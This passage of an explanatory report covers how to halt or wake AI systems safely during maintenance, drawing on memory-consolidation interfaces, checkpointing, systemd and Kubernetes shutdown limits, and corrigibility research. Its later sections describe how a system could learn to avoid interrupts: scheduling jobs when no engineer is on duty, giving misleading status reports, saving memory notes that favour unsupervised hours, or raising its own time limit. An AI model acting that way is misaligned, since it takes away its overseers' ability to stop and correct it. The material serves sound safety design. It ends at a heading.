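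### Working on a copy

The main remedy is to leave the old version alone until a complete new one is ready. For a folder of notes, the procedure could be:

1. The job copies the current notes into a new folder.
2. It makes all its changes there.
3. It checks that the result is complete and makes sure that the operating system has written it to disk, since recent changes may exist only in working memory.
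4. It changes the pointer, a small file that names the folder the harness should use.
5. The harness keeps the old folder until someone is satisfied with the new one.

A halt before step 4 leaves the system with the old notes, and a halt after it leaves the new ones. Step 4 has to be atomic, meaning that it either happens completely or doesn't happen at all. On Unix-like operating systems, the job can do this for a single file by writing the new pointer under a temporary name, then renaming it over the old one. Any program that reads the pointer gets either the complete old version or the complete new one.

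Keeping a copy of the model doubles the storage needed. The eight-billion-parameter model that Behrouz and colleagues tested takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a copy needs another 16.

### Anthropic's Dreams interface

Anthropic offers copy-based maintenance as a service for agents' memory. Its guide, *Dreams*, defines a dream as a job in which a model reads one memory store and up to 100 transcripts of past sessions. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights, which typically takes minutes to a few hours. Anthropic labels the feature a research preview, and developers have to request the version dated 21 April 2026. The details here reflect the documentation as of autumn 2026 and may change.

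By default, a dream doesn't change the store it reads. Anthropic's *Create a Dream* explains that it writes to a new store, which starts as a copy of the original. A dream is always in one of five states:

| State | What is happening | What the new store contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | The dream is waiting to start | Nothing, because it doesn't exist yet |
| Running | The model is reading the inputs and writing the result | At first a copy of the original, then a growing number of changes |
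| Completed | The dream has finished | The full result |
| Failed | An error has stopped the dream | Whatever the dream wrote before the error |
| Canceled | A cancel request has stopped the dream | Whatever the dream wrote before it stopped |

A dream that stops very early may leave no new store. Anthropic's technical reference page *Dream erstellen* adds that only the store from a completed dream holds the complete result.

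If a developer cancels a dream after 50 minutes, its state immediately changes to "canceled" and never changes again. The original store is intact, and the half-finished one can be inspected until the developer deletes it. Repeating the cancel request does nothing, so a developer who lost the connection can safely send it again. Canceling a dream that has already completed returns an error.

Some activity may continue after the cancellation, though. Anthropic's *Cancel a Dream* states that the usage counts, which record how many tokens the dream has processed, can keep changing. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but the bookkeeping may be late or the model may still be finishing a call. For dreams that write into an existing store, the technical reference, also titled *Dreams*, describes one that has just stopped but "is still finishing its last writes". An operator who needs to know that all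 work has ended should therefore wait until both the counts and the store have stopped changing.

Developers can choose to have a dream write into the existing store when they create it. Halting such a dream can leave the agent's live memory half rewritten. Anthropic limits the damage in two ways. The interface won't start a second dream of this kind on the same store until the first has fully stopped. The service also saves a version of each memory whenever it changes, according to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, and keeps old versions for 30 days, or longer if they are recent versions of a memory still in the store. But no single command restores them, so if a cancelled dream had rewritten 300 notes, the developer would have to retrieve 300 old versions and write each one back, probably with a script.

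Microsoft's *Update memories* describes a comparable preview feature that writes memories from conversations into a store the developer specifies. Interrupting this process could still be safe, since the service might apply all the changes in one step.

When a dream completes, Anthropic suggests reviewing the new store, then attaching it to future sessions or discarding it. The interface doesn't require this review, and the guide's sample code passes the new store straight to a new session. A developer who skips the review might not notice that an instruction like Summer Yue's was lost. The harness should refuse to attach a store from a cancelled dream, because a half-edited copy can look like a finished one.

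Cancelling still wastes work. A cancelled dream can't resume because its state is final, so a developer who stops one after 110 minutes has to start another and pay for the tokens again.

### Saving checkpoints

Checkpoints reduce this waste, which averages 60 minutes when a halt comes at a random moment in a two-hour job without them. Suppose the job saves a checkpoint every 10 minutes and each save takes 15 seconds. The saves add

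$$\frac{15\text{ s}}{600\text{ s}} = 2.5\%$$

to the running time, or about three minutes in all. A random halt then wastes about five minutes of work, because on average it comes halfway between two saves. The exact figure is about seven seconds higher, since a halt during a save wastes the full ten minutes before it.

Each halt therefore wastes about 55 minutes less, but every job takes three minutes longer. The checkpoints save computing time overall if people halt more than about one job in 18.

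When halts are rarer, the job should save less often. Let $c$ be the length of a save, $\tau$ the time between saves and $M$ the average running time between halts, all in minutes. The share of time lost is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M}$$

which is smallest when $\tau = \sqrt{2cM}$. If people halt one two-hour job in 25, $M$ is 3,000 minutes and the best interval is about 39 minutes. Saving every 10 minutes would cost less than two extra minutes per job. That may be worth paying, because an operator who stands to lose at most ten minutes of work has less reason to hesitate when a job looks suspicious.

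The 15 seconds are an assumption, and a training job may need longer. Its checkpoint must include the weights, the job's place in the training data and the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. Adam, a common method, keeps two averages per weight. At four bytes each, they add 64 gigabytes to the 16 gigabytes of weights in the eight-billion-parameter model. Saving all 80 gigabytes in 15 seconds requires storage that can write more than five gigabytes a second. Behrouz and colleagues' second step trains only a small set of added parameters, so its checkpoints could be much smaller.

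The job should write each checkpoint to a new file and keep the previous one until the save is complete. Otherwise, a halt during the save could destroy the only usable copy. Keeping several older checkpoints is also useful. If an operator halts a job because it has been learning from corrupted data, the latest checkpoint probably contains the fault, and the job has to restart from one saved before the corruption began.

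### Making repeated steps harmless

A job that resumes from a checkpoint repeats whatever it did after the last save. This is harmless if the repeated step replaces a note's text with the same text, but a step that adds a line to a note will add it twice. Programmers call an operation idempotent if repeating it has no further effect, and cancelling a dream is an example.

Repeated steps can cause subtle errors. OpenClaw's memory job scores candidates for long-term memory partly by frequency. If a similar job counted the same conversations twice after a restart, it might promote a trivial remark.

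One remedy is to give every operation its own number and skip those already on a list of completed operations. The job has to save each change and its entry on the list together. If it saves the change first and stops before updating the list, it will repeat the change after the restart. If it updates the list first, it may never make the change.

### The final switch

Renaming a pointer takes a fraction of a second, but the old version may have changed since the job copied it. Suppose the job copies an agent's notes at 3:00 and the owner tells the agent at 3:30 never to use a certain supplier again. Switching to the new notes at 5:00 would erase that instruction unless someone had added it to the new version. The same could presumably happen to a note that an agent adds to its original memory store after a dream has copied the store.

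The harness can avoid losing changes made during the job by listing them and applying them to the new version just before the switch. If the job has rewritten one of the changed notes, the harness needs a rule for which text to keep, or a person has to choose. Anthropic's memory interface can detect some of these conflicts by letting an update include a hash, a short fingerprint of the text that the program last read. If the stored text has a different fingerprint, the service rejects the update and the program has to read the note again.

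Sessions that are already running complicate the switch further. Anthropic lets developers attach a memory store only when they create a session, so a long session keeps using the old store after new sessions have moved to the new one. An instruction given in the old session wouldn't reach the new ones. The developer shouldn't delete the original store until the last session using it has ended.

### Changes to outside systems

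Restoring the agent's memory from a copy doesn't undo an email it has already sent. A harness can restore an old file, but reversing a payment takes a refund, which is a new action that can fail. In *The Law of Stop*, a preprint on the law and history of halting dangerous systems, Perez (2026) notes that a clean stop has to deal in turn with each task the agent has scheduled and each instruction it has sent.

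Most internal maintenance doesn't need to act on outside systems, so the simplest solution is to give the job no access to them. If the job does need to trigger something outside, such as a message to customers, it can add the action to a list that the harness processes only after the switch. Halting the job before the switch then prevents every action on the list.

Once the harness starts on the list, it can be halted after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded doing so. After a restart, its records won't show whether the payment went out. A unique number on each payment lets the bank reject a duplicate, but only if the bank checks for repeated numbers.

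### Machines that need an ordered stop

Some AI systems control machinery, which can't always stop safely where it is. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), usually known as IEC 60204-1, is an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines. It defines three categories of stop, and each has a rough counterpart in maintenance:

| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart in maintenance |
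|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | The operating system kills the job |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, then the power goes off | The job saves a checkpoint and exits, and the operating system kills it if it takes too long |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | The job pauses, and the model stays loaded for outside work |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop and category 1 a controlled one. Category 2 isn't acceptable as an emergency stop because it leaves the power on.

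If the power is cut at once, a heavy machine can keep moving with nothing to brake it. Schneider Electric warns users to keep people away while a machine coasts down. Control Design, a trade publication, notes that this kind of stop, called category 0 in the American standard NFPA 79, also requires a reset to the initial state. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 robot controller gives category 1 as the default for automatic stops. In a category 1 stop, the robot's motors brake the arm, and the controller cuts the power after about one second.

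A chemical plant needs a longer shutdown sequence. Perez explains that cutting power or closing a valve without regard to what is happening inside can cause the runaway reaction or gas release that the shutdown was supposed to prevent. In a simplified example, operators stop adding raw materials, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, and only then release the pressure and turn off the power.

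Even a planned shutdown is risky. The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB)'s *Safety Digest* describes startups and shutdowns as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It cites a study of refineries in which half of all process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events (*CSB Releases Safety Digest on Startups and Shutdowns*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2018). That figure doesn't separate shutdowns from the other events, but a plant that has shut down usually has to start up again, so a needless halt exposes people to both risks.

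An AI system that helps run the plant doesn't have to stay on during the shutdown. Plants have separate safety systems, made up of sensors, control logic and valves, that bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set limit. Perez adds that in a common design, a loss of power or signal has the same effect. An operator could therefore halt the AI immediately and leave the safety system to run the slower sequence. The AI must not be able to change the safety system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware, later named Triton, built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers.

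After a halt, the machinery must also stay safe without further help. Perez describes the accident at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013, when an engineer parked an oil train on a slope with too few hand brakes set. The train was also held by air brakes, which relied on a running locomotive for pressure. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure gradually leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The resulting fire and explosions killed 47 people.

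A security agent might block an intruder by renewing a one-hour ban every 50 minutes. Halting the agent would do no visible damage at first, but the intruder could get back in within an hour. Before relying on the halt, the operator should make the ban permanent or have another program renew it.

### How much waiting is still necessary?

When maintenance changes only notes or weights, a well-designed system has almost no technical reason to delay a halt. If the job works on a copy, the operating system can kill it at any moment and the old version will still be usable. At most, the harness might delay the halt for the fraction of a second it takes to switch to the new version, unless the switch is indivisible. Waiting 15 seconds for a last checkpoint saves some computing but isn't needed for safety.

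Consolidating a copy of the agent's memory also makes it easier to wake the agent early. If an emergency comes an hour into the job, the unfinished copy is kept for later and the agent can return to work with its old memory, lacking only what it would have learned that night.

Jobs that write in place need more care, because someone may have to repair the result before the system can safely resume. The repair can usually wait until the system has stopped, so it delays only the restart.

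The hardest case is an AI system that is the only thing keeping a machine safe, such as a drone with no separate autopilot. Stopping its software in mid-air could injure someone on the ground, so the drone needs time to land or hand over control. A backup controller would remove most of that delay. While flying without one, the drone shouldn't start maintenance that would prevent it from steering.

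## Should a system ever be allowed to postpone or ignore an interrupt?

A system can reasonably postpone an interrupt for a few seconds to finish a write or save a checkpoint, provided something outside it enforces the time limit. It can sometimes sensibly postpone a wake for longer, because waking a system is pointless if it isn't fit to work. It is much harder to defend letting a system decide how long to keep running after an authorised person has ordered a halt.

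### Four designs

If an authorised person sends an interrupt ten minutes into a two-hour consolidation job, the system's response depends on which of four designs the developers chose.

| Design | What the job does | What limits the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate obedience | Stops or pauses as soon as the signal reaches the mechanism that enforces it | The interrupt latency |
| Bounded deferral | Continues for a short time, such as 20 seconds, to reach a safe state | A timer outside the system, which then ends the job |
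| Deferral at the system's discretion | Continues until the system decides that stopping is acceptable | Nothing outside the system |
| Refusal | Continues as if nobody had sent the interrupt | The length of the job |

A rule in the system's own code to stop within 20 seconds isn't bounded deferral, because a hung system would never carry it out.

While a maintenance job is running, people outside the system can't tell whether the system is postponing an interrupt by choice or refusing it. For example, a task under the Model Context Protocol can keep showing "working" after the client has cancelled it.

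### Wakes and halts

Developers can design wakes and halts differently. Postponing a wake leaves an outside problem unattended, but the system usually isn't the cause and someone else may be able to deal with it. If the system postpones a halt, the job it keeps running may be causing the harm. If the job is isolated, though, a late wake can do more harm than a late halt.

The operating system can kill a job without the job's cooperation, but waking an agent requires a model with usable context. An agent woken halfway through rewriting its memory in place might respond to the emergency with the rule "ask before deleting anything" missing from its context. If no copy of the old memory exists, waiting a minute may be safer than responding instantly.

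If the system takes too long to wake, the operator can also order a halt and give the emergency to someone else. If the system postpones the halt, the operator's only stronger measure is to intervene at a lower layer, such as the host machine or its power supply.

### Reasons to let a system wait

The most concrete reason to postpone an interrupt is that a sudden stop may corrupt whatever the system is changing. systemd, which manages services on most Linux computers, lets other programs delay a shutdown for this reason, and its *Inhibitor Locks* gives the example of a package manager in the middle of an upgrade. But a maintenance job that works on a copy is safe to stop at almost any moment, and a short, bounded delay can cover the final write. If a job needs ten minutes to become safe to stop, its developers should usually redesign it.

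An interrupt may also be a mistake or an attack. Perez points out that anyone can press the stop button on an escalator, and that pressing it needlessly can injure riders. An AI system's harness can deal with much of this risk by checking who sent the command. The system itself is in a poor position to judge whether an emergency is real, particularly if maintenance has cut it off from outside information.

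Failing to stop a system can be worse than stopping it needlessly. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days after an employee stopped the escalator. Perez also had two language models classify reports of AI harm, and they found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained. All of these incidents involved harm, so the figure doesn't measure how often people stop AI systems needlessly. It does suggest that a design that makes stopping harder needs a good justification.

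A third argument is that the system may have the best information about how close it is to a safe state. For example, the operator may not know that a job is two seconds from finishing a file. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives some support to the general idea in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, which defines the problem relative to particular circumstances because the desirable response to a shutdown request may vary between them.

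The system can report how close the file is to completion without having the final say on whether to wait. It can report that it needs two more seconds, and the outside timer can allow up to 20. The system can also know how close the file is to completion without knowing what damage waiting might do elsewhere.

Obedience can also reduce performance. Thorstad discusses a method by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to be neutral about how long they run. In a simple game, such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a long one, even if the long run would let it collect far more coins. This is a good objection to that way of training a model, but a weak one against an override in the harness or the operating system, which works without changing the model's preferences.

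### Reasons not to

If people halt a system because they suspect a fault, letting it decide when to stop means relying on the part that may be faulty. This is particularly risky during maintenance, because a model with only half of its new weights may make different decisions from both the old version and the finished one, and nobody will have tested it in that state.

The objection is weaker when the system isn't under suspicion, such as when an operator halts a job because electricity has become expensive. Developers could also let a separate program, which maintenance can't change, decide whether to postpone an interrupt. This program would meet the objection if it also enforced a limit on postponement, but then the design would be bounded deferral.

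People also can't check the system's reasons in time. Suppose the system reports that stopping now would destroy its memory, and an engineer needs five minutes to find out whether this is true. If the emergency causes 100 units of harm a minute, it will cause 500 units during the check. An outside program can verify some reasons almost instantly, such as whether the job is renaming a pointer or writing a checkpoint. Developers could therefore let the job postpone a halt only for events that such a program can observe.

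Short delays also add up. A system that asks for 20 more seconds 90 times delays the halt by half an hour. Each request can look reasonable by itself, because 20 more seconds of harm may be less than all the harm a sudden stop would cause. But the 90 delays together avoid that larger harm only once. A single timer solves this problem if it starts with the first interrupt, keeps running, and can't be restarted by the system or later interrupts.

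### A worked example

Suppose a sudden halt costs 60 units in lost work and repairs, and waiting would avoid all of it. A real emergency costs 100 units for every minute that the system keeps running. If $p$ is the chance that the emergency is real and $d$ is the delay in minutes, waiting is worthwhile when

$$100 \times p \times d < 60$$

A 20-second delay costs at most $100 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 33$ units. That is less than 60, so the delay is worth accepting even if the emergency is certainly real. A 30-minute delay in a real emergency costs 3,000 units, so it is worthwhile only if

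$$p < \frac{60}{3{,}000} = 2\%$$

The same formula gives the longest worthwhile delay for other probabilities:

| Chance that the emergency is real | Longest worthwhile delay |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36 seconds |
| 50% | 72 seconds |
| 10% | 6 minutes |
| 2% | 30 minutes |

These limits are lower when the job is built to stop safely. If it works on a copy and a sudden halt does only 2 units of harm, a 20-second delay is worthwhile only when the chance of a real emergency is below 6%, and a 30-minute delay only when it is below one in 1,500.

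The calculation assumes that harm builds up steadily. If it compounds, as with a spreading virus, long delays are even harder to justify.

### Who estimates the chance of a real emergency?

Whether to allow a long delay depends almost entirely on $p$, and a system that estimates $p$ for itself can easily get it wrong. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 maintenance jobs and a real emergency occurs during 10 of them. Staff halt nine of those 10 jobs and mistakenly halt 10 healthy ones.

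The relevant value of $p$ is the chance of an emergency given that somebody has ordered a halt. Nine of the 19 halts were justified, so $p$ is about 47%. The expected loss from a 30-minute delay is then about 1,420 units, and the longest worthwhile delay is 76 seconds. A system that used only the overall rate of emergencies would put $p$ at 0.1%, calculate an expected loss of 3 units for the same 30-minute delay, and wait.

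Thorstad argues that, in general, a person's request to shut down is credible evidence that continuing could have very bad results, so an agent that receives one should raise its estimate of the danger. He sees this as a reason an agent might comply willingly. Whether trained systems respond this way is a separate question.

Assuming that halts are independent, an operator would need to see 149 needless halts in a row to be 95% confident that $p$ is below 2%. A team with that record should find out what keeps causing the false halts instead of teaching the system to postpone them.

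The operator is therefore the better choice to estimate $p$, and can do so before the job starts, using records of past interrupts. The operator can then set a fixed time limit for each kind of trigger. The limit might be 20 seconds for a halt from a named engineer, for example, and several minutes for a wake from a sensor with many false alarms.

### Delay locks and block locks in Linux

Linux computers have used a form of bounded deferral for years. Programs can take two main kinds of systemd "inhibitor lock" to delay a shutdown or keep the computer from going to sleep.

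A delay lock holds up the operation for a limited time. An office program might use one to save open documents. When a user requests a shutdown, systemd notifies the program, which saves its files and releases the lock. If the program takes too long, systemd ignores the lock and shuts down the computer anyway. The default limit is five seconds, according to the *logind.conf* manual page.

A block lock has no time limit. Shutdown requests fail until the program releases the lock or a user with sufficient privileges overrides it. If the program crashes, the operating system releases the lock. But a program that hangs keeps its lock, so someone has to notice and intervene.

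Programs need permission to take either kind of lock, and systemd's documentation suggests that delay locks should be easier to get permission for, because they affect the rest of the computer much less. Each lock carries a short explanation that other users can read, such as "Upgrade in progress". This text helps an administrator decide what to do, but because the program writes it, it doesn't prove that the upgrade is still making progress.

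Before version 257, systemd ignored block locks when the request came from root, the administrator account with full control of the computer. The systemd release notes for version 257 say that block locks now apply to root as well, which should make them easier to understand and help prevent accidental shutdowns. Administrators can still remove a lock or use a command option to ignore it. Programs that want the older, weaker behaviour can use a third type of lock, "block-weak", which systemd doesn't enforce against privileged users or the user who owns the lock.

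The change caused problems relevant to any system that can refuse an interrupt. Ubuntu's *System fails to restart after install* records a restart command that failed even when the user ran it with administrator rights. In Fedora 42, the GNOME desktop sometimes didn't show which program was holding up a shutdown. According to Fedora's *Poweroff/reboot doesn't work in GNOME, when an inhibitor is held*, everything then looked normal, but the computer stayed on. Someone who orders an AI system to halt and sees no error might assume it has stopped.

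People may also get used to overriding the lock. Kukuk (2024), an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, warned in *systemd v257 git* that administrators would soon add the override option by default, or create a shortcut that always included it. He thought this would make the change "void". His message is a prediction and includes no data. The risk is plausible for AI maintenance too, since operators who have dismissed many needless warnings may not read an important one.

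By default, a program's block lock on shutdown applies to the power button, but closing a laptop's lid puts the computer to sleep despite a block lock on sleep. Few users would guess this. A designer shouldn't assume that a physical button is an out-of-band override, because if software reads the button and decides what to do, pressing it only sends a request.

### Kubernetes' grace period

Kubernetes, the program for running server software, comes closer to what an AI system would need, because it ends with a forced kill. It runs applications in units called pods. A program called the kubelet manages the pods on each machine. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what happens when someone deletes a pod:

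1. Kubernetes records a deadline, by default 30 seconds away.
2. If the developer has supplied a clean-up routine, the kubelet runs it.
3. The kubelet has a termination signal sent to the main process in each container (the isolated environment that holds part of the application), so that the process can save its work and exit.
4. At the deadline, any process that is still running receives a kill signal, which it can't ignore.

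If the clean-up routine from step 2 is still running at the deadline, the kubelet extends the deadline by two seconds. It does this only once, so a slow routine can't keep delaying the pod's shutdown.

Whoever writes the pod's specification can set a longer or shorter grace period, and whoever deletes the pod can override it. The table compares these rules with systemd's.

| Mechanism | Default limit | Who can lengthen it | Who can end the wait early |
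|---|---|---|---|
| systemd delay lock | 5 seconds | An administrator or a privileged program | The program, by releasing the lock |
| systemd block lock | None | Not applicable | The program or a privileged user |
| Kubernetes grace period | 30 seconds, plus 2 for a slow clean-up routine | Whoever writes the specification or deletes the pod | The application, by exiting, or someone who forces the deletion |

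In the worked example, a sudden halt did as much harm as letting a real emergency continue for 36 seconds. Waiting systemd's default five seconds would do at most about 8 units of harm and Kubernetes' default 32 seconds about 53, so both defaults would be acceptable there.

But the Kubernetes deadline can move, because if the kubelet restarts during the wait, it begins again with the full grace period. A restart after 29 seconds would give the pod 59 seconds in total, for a loss of 98 units. An outside timer for an AI system should store the original deadline somewhere that survives a restart.

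Forcing a deletion has a drawback too. Kubernetes immediately removes its record of the pod and frees the name for a replacement, without waiting for the machine to confirm that the old processes have ended. If the pod was consolidating an agent's memory, the replacement could start changing the same files while the old job was still writing to them.

### When a program can change its own limit

Kubernetes also relies on systemd when a whole machine shuts down. Kubernetes' *Node Shutdowns* explains that the kubelet takes a delay lock to give its pods time to finish. The five seconds that systemd allows are often too short for this, so under the design in *KEP-2000*, the kubelet compares systemd's limit with the time it has been configured to use. If the limit is too low, the kubelet writes a new settings file and tells systemd to reload its configuration, which means the kubelet can easily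 raise a limit that is meant to constrain it.

An administrator chose the kubelet's setting, and a server with dozens of applications may well need more than five seconds. But the kubelet still has permission to raise its own time limit. A maintenance job with the same permission could turn a 20-second limit into an hour if it had a bug or someone had tampered with it.

On Ubuntu the kubelet's attempt could fail because of how the configuration files were named. When several files set the limit, systemd uses the one whose name comes last alphabetically. Maksymiuk (2021), in *unattended-upgrades conflicts with kubernetes gracefullshutdown*, reported that the file from Ubuntu's automatic upgrade program came after the kubelet's and held the limit at 30 seconds. Another user found the same setting on a desktop computer and complained in Launchpad's *InhibitDelayMaxSec set to 30s (unreasonable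 delay)* (2025) that 30 seconds was too long.

An application may therefore get less time than its developer planned. Suppose a pod has a 60-second grace period, but the machine allows 30 seconds for shutdown and reserves the last 10 for essential system pods. Under the rule in KEP-2000, the pod gets 20 seconds. A job that needs 45 seconds to save a checkpoint would pass a test that deletes the pod, but would lose its work when the machine shut down.

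### Stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning

Experts from AI companies, government institutes and universities met in Singapore in May 2026 to discuss AI safety. The eighth of ten principles in the resulting guidance on AI agents is interruptibility. It requires that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.

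The central recommendation for developers is to make shutdown and override privileges of the surrounding system, outside the agent's reasoning. A model might reason that the memory job is nearly done and the operator would want it to finish, but that conclusion would not affect whether the job stops. Organisations that deploy agents decide what should trigger an intervention and how severe it should be, from slowing the agent down, through pausing and isolating it, to ending it. Whoever controls the agent's environment is also responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary.

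This principle rules out refusing an interrupt or deferring it at the agent's discretion. It is less clear whether it allows bounded deferral. "At any point" seems to require immediate obedience, while "safely" could allow a short delay to reach a safe state. The principle sets no maximum delay and doesn't mention internal maintenance. A 20-second limit enforced by the operating system seems compatible with it. A two-hour limit would satisfy the wording on tampering, but it would let a two-hour job finish despite the interrupt.

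The principle is what a large group of specialists could agree on, drawing on company practices and government frameworks. It isn't an experimental result, but its main recommendation is well supported by ordinary computing, where the kill signal works for the same reason.

### What an outside time limit can't solve

A time limit on postponing an interrupt still allows any harm that can be done within that time. A 20-second grace period, for example, is long enough for several bank transfers. If an attacker controls the agent, warning it of the interrupt may even make things worse, because the attacker then knows that time is running out.

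The harness can reduce this risk by halting the job in two steps. It first cuts off the job's tools, network connection and credentials, and restricts it to writing in a separate checkpoint folder. The job then has 20 seconds to save its work before the operating system kills it. This wouldn't suit a system that has to land a drone or cool a reactor, since it needs its controls until something else takes over. A job that only rewrites notes or weights rarely needs that access while it shuts down.

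Nor does the limit cover programs and sub-agents running elsewhere, which need their own deadlines.

Meeting the deadline also doesn't show that the saved state is sound, so the system shouldn't resume from it automatically after a halt for suspected misbehaviour.

Wakes raise another problem, because a timer can end maintenance but can't make a system ready for work. Suppose the security agent has two minutes to respond to a wake and fails. Killing the consolidation job frees the processor, but the intrusion still goes uninvestigated. The operator has to decide beforehand what happens next. For example, the harness could start the agent from its old memory and call the engineer on duty at the same time.

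## Could a system learn to avoid interrupts, or lose its obedience to them during maintenance?

Both could happen. A system that earns rewards for finishing maintenance jobs can learn to avoid whatever stops it from finishing. Maintenance can also erase an instruction or a trained habit of stopping on request, even if the system has no motive to avoid interrupts. Most of the theory is about motives, and it wasn't written with maintenance in mind.

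Suppose a system gets a reward of 10 for finishing a maintenance job and 2 if someone interrupts it. The chance of an interrupt is 30%. At a cost of 1, the system can make sure that none arrives, for example by starting the job when no engineer is on duty. If it doesn't do this, its expected reward is

$$0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 2 = 7.6$$

Avoiding interrupts raises this by 2.4, to 10. Subtracting the penalty of 1 for avoiding them leaves a net gain of 1.4, so a plain reward-maximiser will avoid interrupts even if it doesn't fear being switched off or value its own survival.

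An override in the operating system doesn't remove this problem. The kill signal would still work, but the system would have arranged for nobody to send it. A misleading status report could have the same effect. Waking the system for an emergency also works only if the model, once the harness has loaded it, attends to the emergency.

### Changing the goal

Developers could change what the system is rewarded for. The table shows the expected reward under several such changes.

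| Change | Allowing interrupts | Avoiding them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 9 |
| A fine of 2 for avoiding interrupts | 7.6 | 7 |
| The full 10 for interrupted jobs too | 10 | 9 |
| Finishing counts as −20 whenever people would have interrupted | 7.6 | 0 |
| The system learns as if interrupts never happened | 10 | 9 |

All four changes remove the gain, but each has a weakness. A fine works only for the kinds of avoidance that developers can recognise. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that a fine leaves the underlying incentive in place, so the system has a reason to search for methods the fine doesn't cover.

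Rewarding a system for interrupted jobs works only if the amount is right. In the example, the system gains by avoiding interrupts if an interrupted job earns less than about 6.7. If an interrupted job earns more than about 11.4 and the system can provoke an interrupt for a penalty of 1, it gains by provoking one. The smaller the penalties for avoiding or provoking interrupts, the closer the reward for an interrupted job has to be to 10.

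The −20 represents a system that treats an interrupt as evidence that finishing would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this idea as the "off-switch game", in which a system wants what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that their result depends on the system already trying to serve the person's interests, which is an unsolved problem. The result can also fail when the person or the system has only part of the relevant information.

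### Safe interruptibility

The last row of the table is close to what Orseau and Armstrong call safe interruptibility in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In one of their examples, a robot gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in. The robot may then learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

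In their model, an interrupt temporarily replaces the action the system chose with another, such as stopping. A system is safely interruptible if its learned behaviour still approaches whatever would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. The interrupts may slow its learning, but their influence on what it learns must eventually disappear.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

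$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning is called off-policy because it uses the best action available in the new situation, even if the system then does something else. Sarsa uses the action the system actually takes.

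Suppose the system is halfway through a job, where finishing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 2, without discounting. When an interrupt forces it to stop, Q-learning still values the halfway point at 10, because finishing remains the action with the highest estimated value. Sarsa uses 2 for that run. With a 30% chance of interruption, its estimate settles around 7.6, so it learns to prefer avoiding the interrupt, which is worth 9. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change. After an interrupt, Sarsa updates its estimate with an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the interrupt imposed.

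The proof for Q-learning requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other. The system must keep trying every action in each situation, but its random exploration must fade over time so that it ends up choosing the actions it rates highest.

A further condition is awkward for an emergency stop. If an interrupt always worked, the system might never find out what happens when it continues, so early in training some interrupts have to fail. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, an interrupt in a situation that the system has visited $n$ times works with probability

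$$1 - \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, reliability is 90% after 100 visits and reaches 99% only after 10,000. A smaller $c$ gives more reliable interrupts at the start but fewer chances to learn. An operator who needs every halt to work can't rely on this proof during training.

Hudson objects more broadly that the approach works only if the situations the system reasons about don't include the system itself or the shutdown signals. A job that can edit its own interrupt code violates that restriction, so the result doesn't cover a system changing itself.

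Orseau and Armstrong left two relevant questions open. The first was whether all learning methods can easily be made safely interruptible. They named policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as a doubtful case, and developers usually use methods of this type when they apply reinforcement learning to language models. The second was how to handle scheduled interrupts, such as one every night at 2 a.m. A system should prepare its unfinished work for such an interrupt without resisting it, which may require a completely different solution.

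### What replaying old work could teach

Applying these results to maintenance is an inference, but some consolidation jobs do replay stored experience and train on it. Suppose the store contains 100 maintenance jobs with the rewards from the opening example, and engineers interrupted 30 of them, all during working hours. Training that reinforces whatever preceded a high reward would then favour starting jobs at night, even if the system had no concept of an engineer.

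A system could also learn to avoid interrupts through its text memory, without any change to its weights. A job that looks for patterns in old transcripts might write the note "jobs started after midnight finish more often". Following this note would help the system avoid supervision, even though it looks like a harmless efficiency tip. A person who reads the notes could find and delete it, which is much harder with something stored in weights.

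Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes as a remedy is also likely to bias learning. Suppose a fast, careless method goes wrong in 40 jobs out of 100 and staff halt all 40. Once those episodes are deleted, the method has a perfect record and looks better than a careful method that fails 5% of the time.

The idea in *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) is roughly to update the weights after an interrupt as if the system had received exactly the reward it expected. If the system expected a reward of 10 for finishing a job but got 2 because it was interrupted, a replay job could record 10. But if staff halted the job because it was corrupting files, the system would get full credit for corrupting them. The training data should therefore treat the interrupt as neutral and penalise the fault separately.

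### Corrigibility and self-modification

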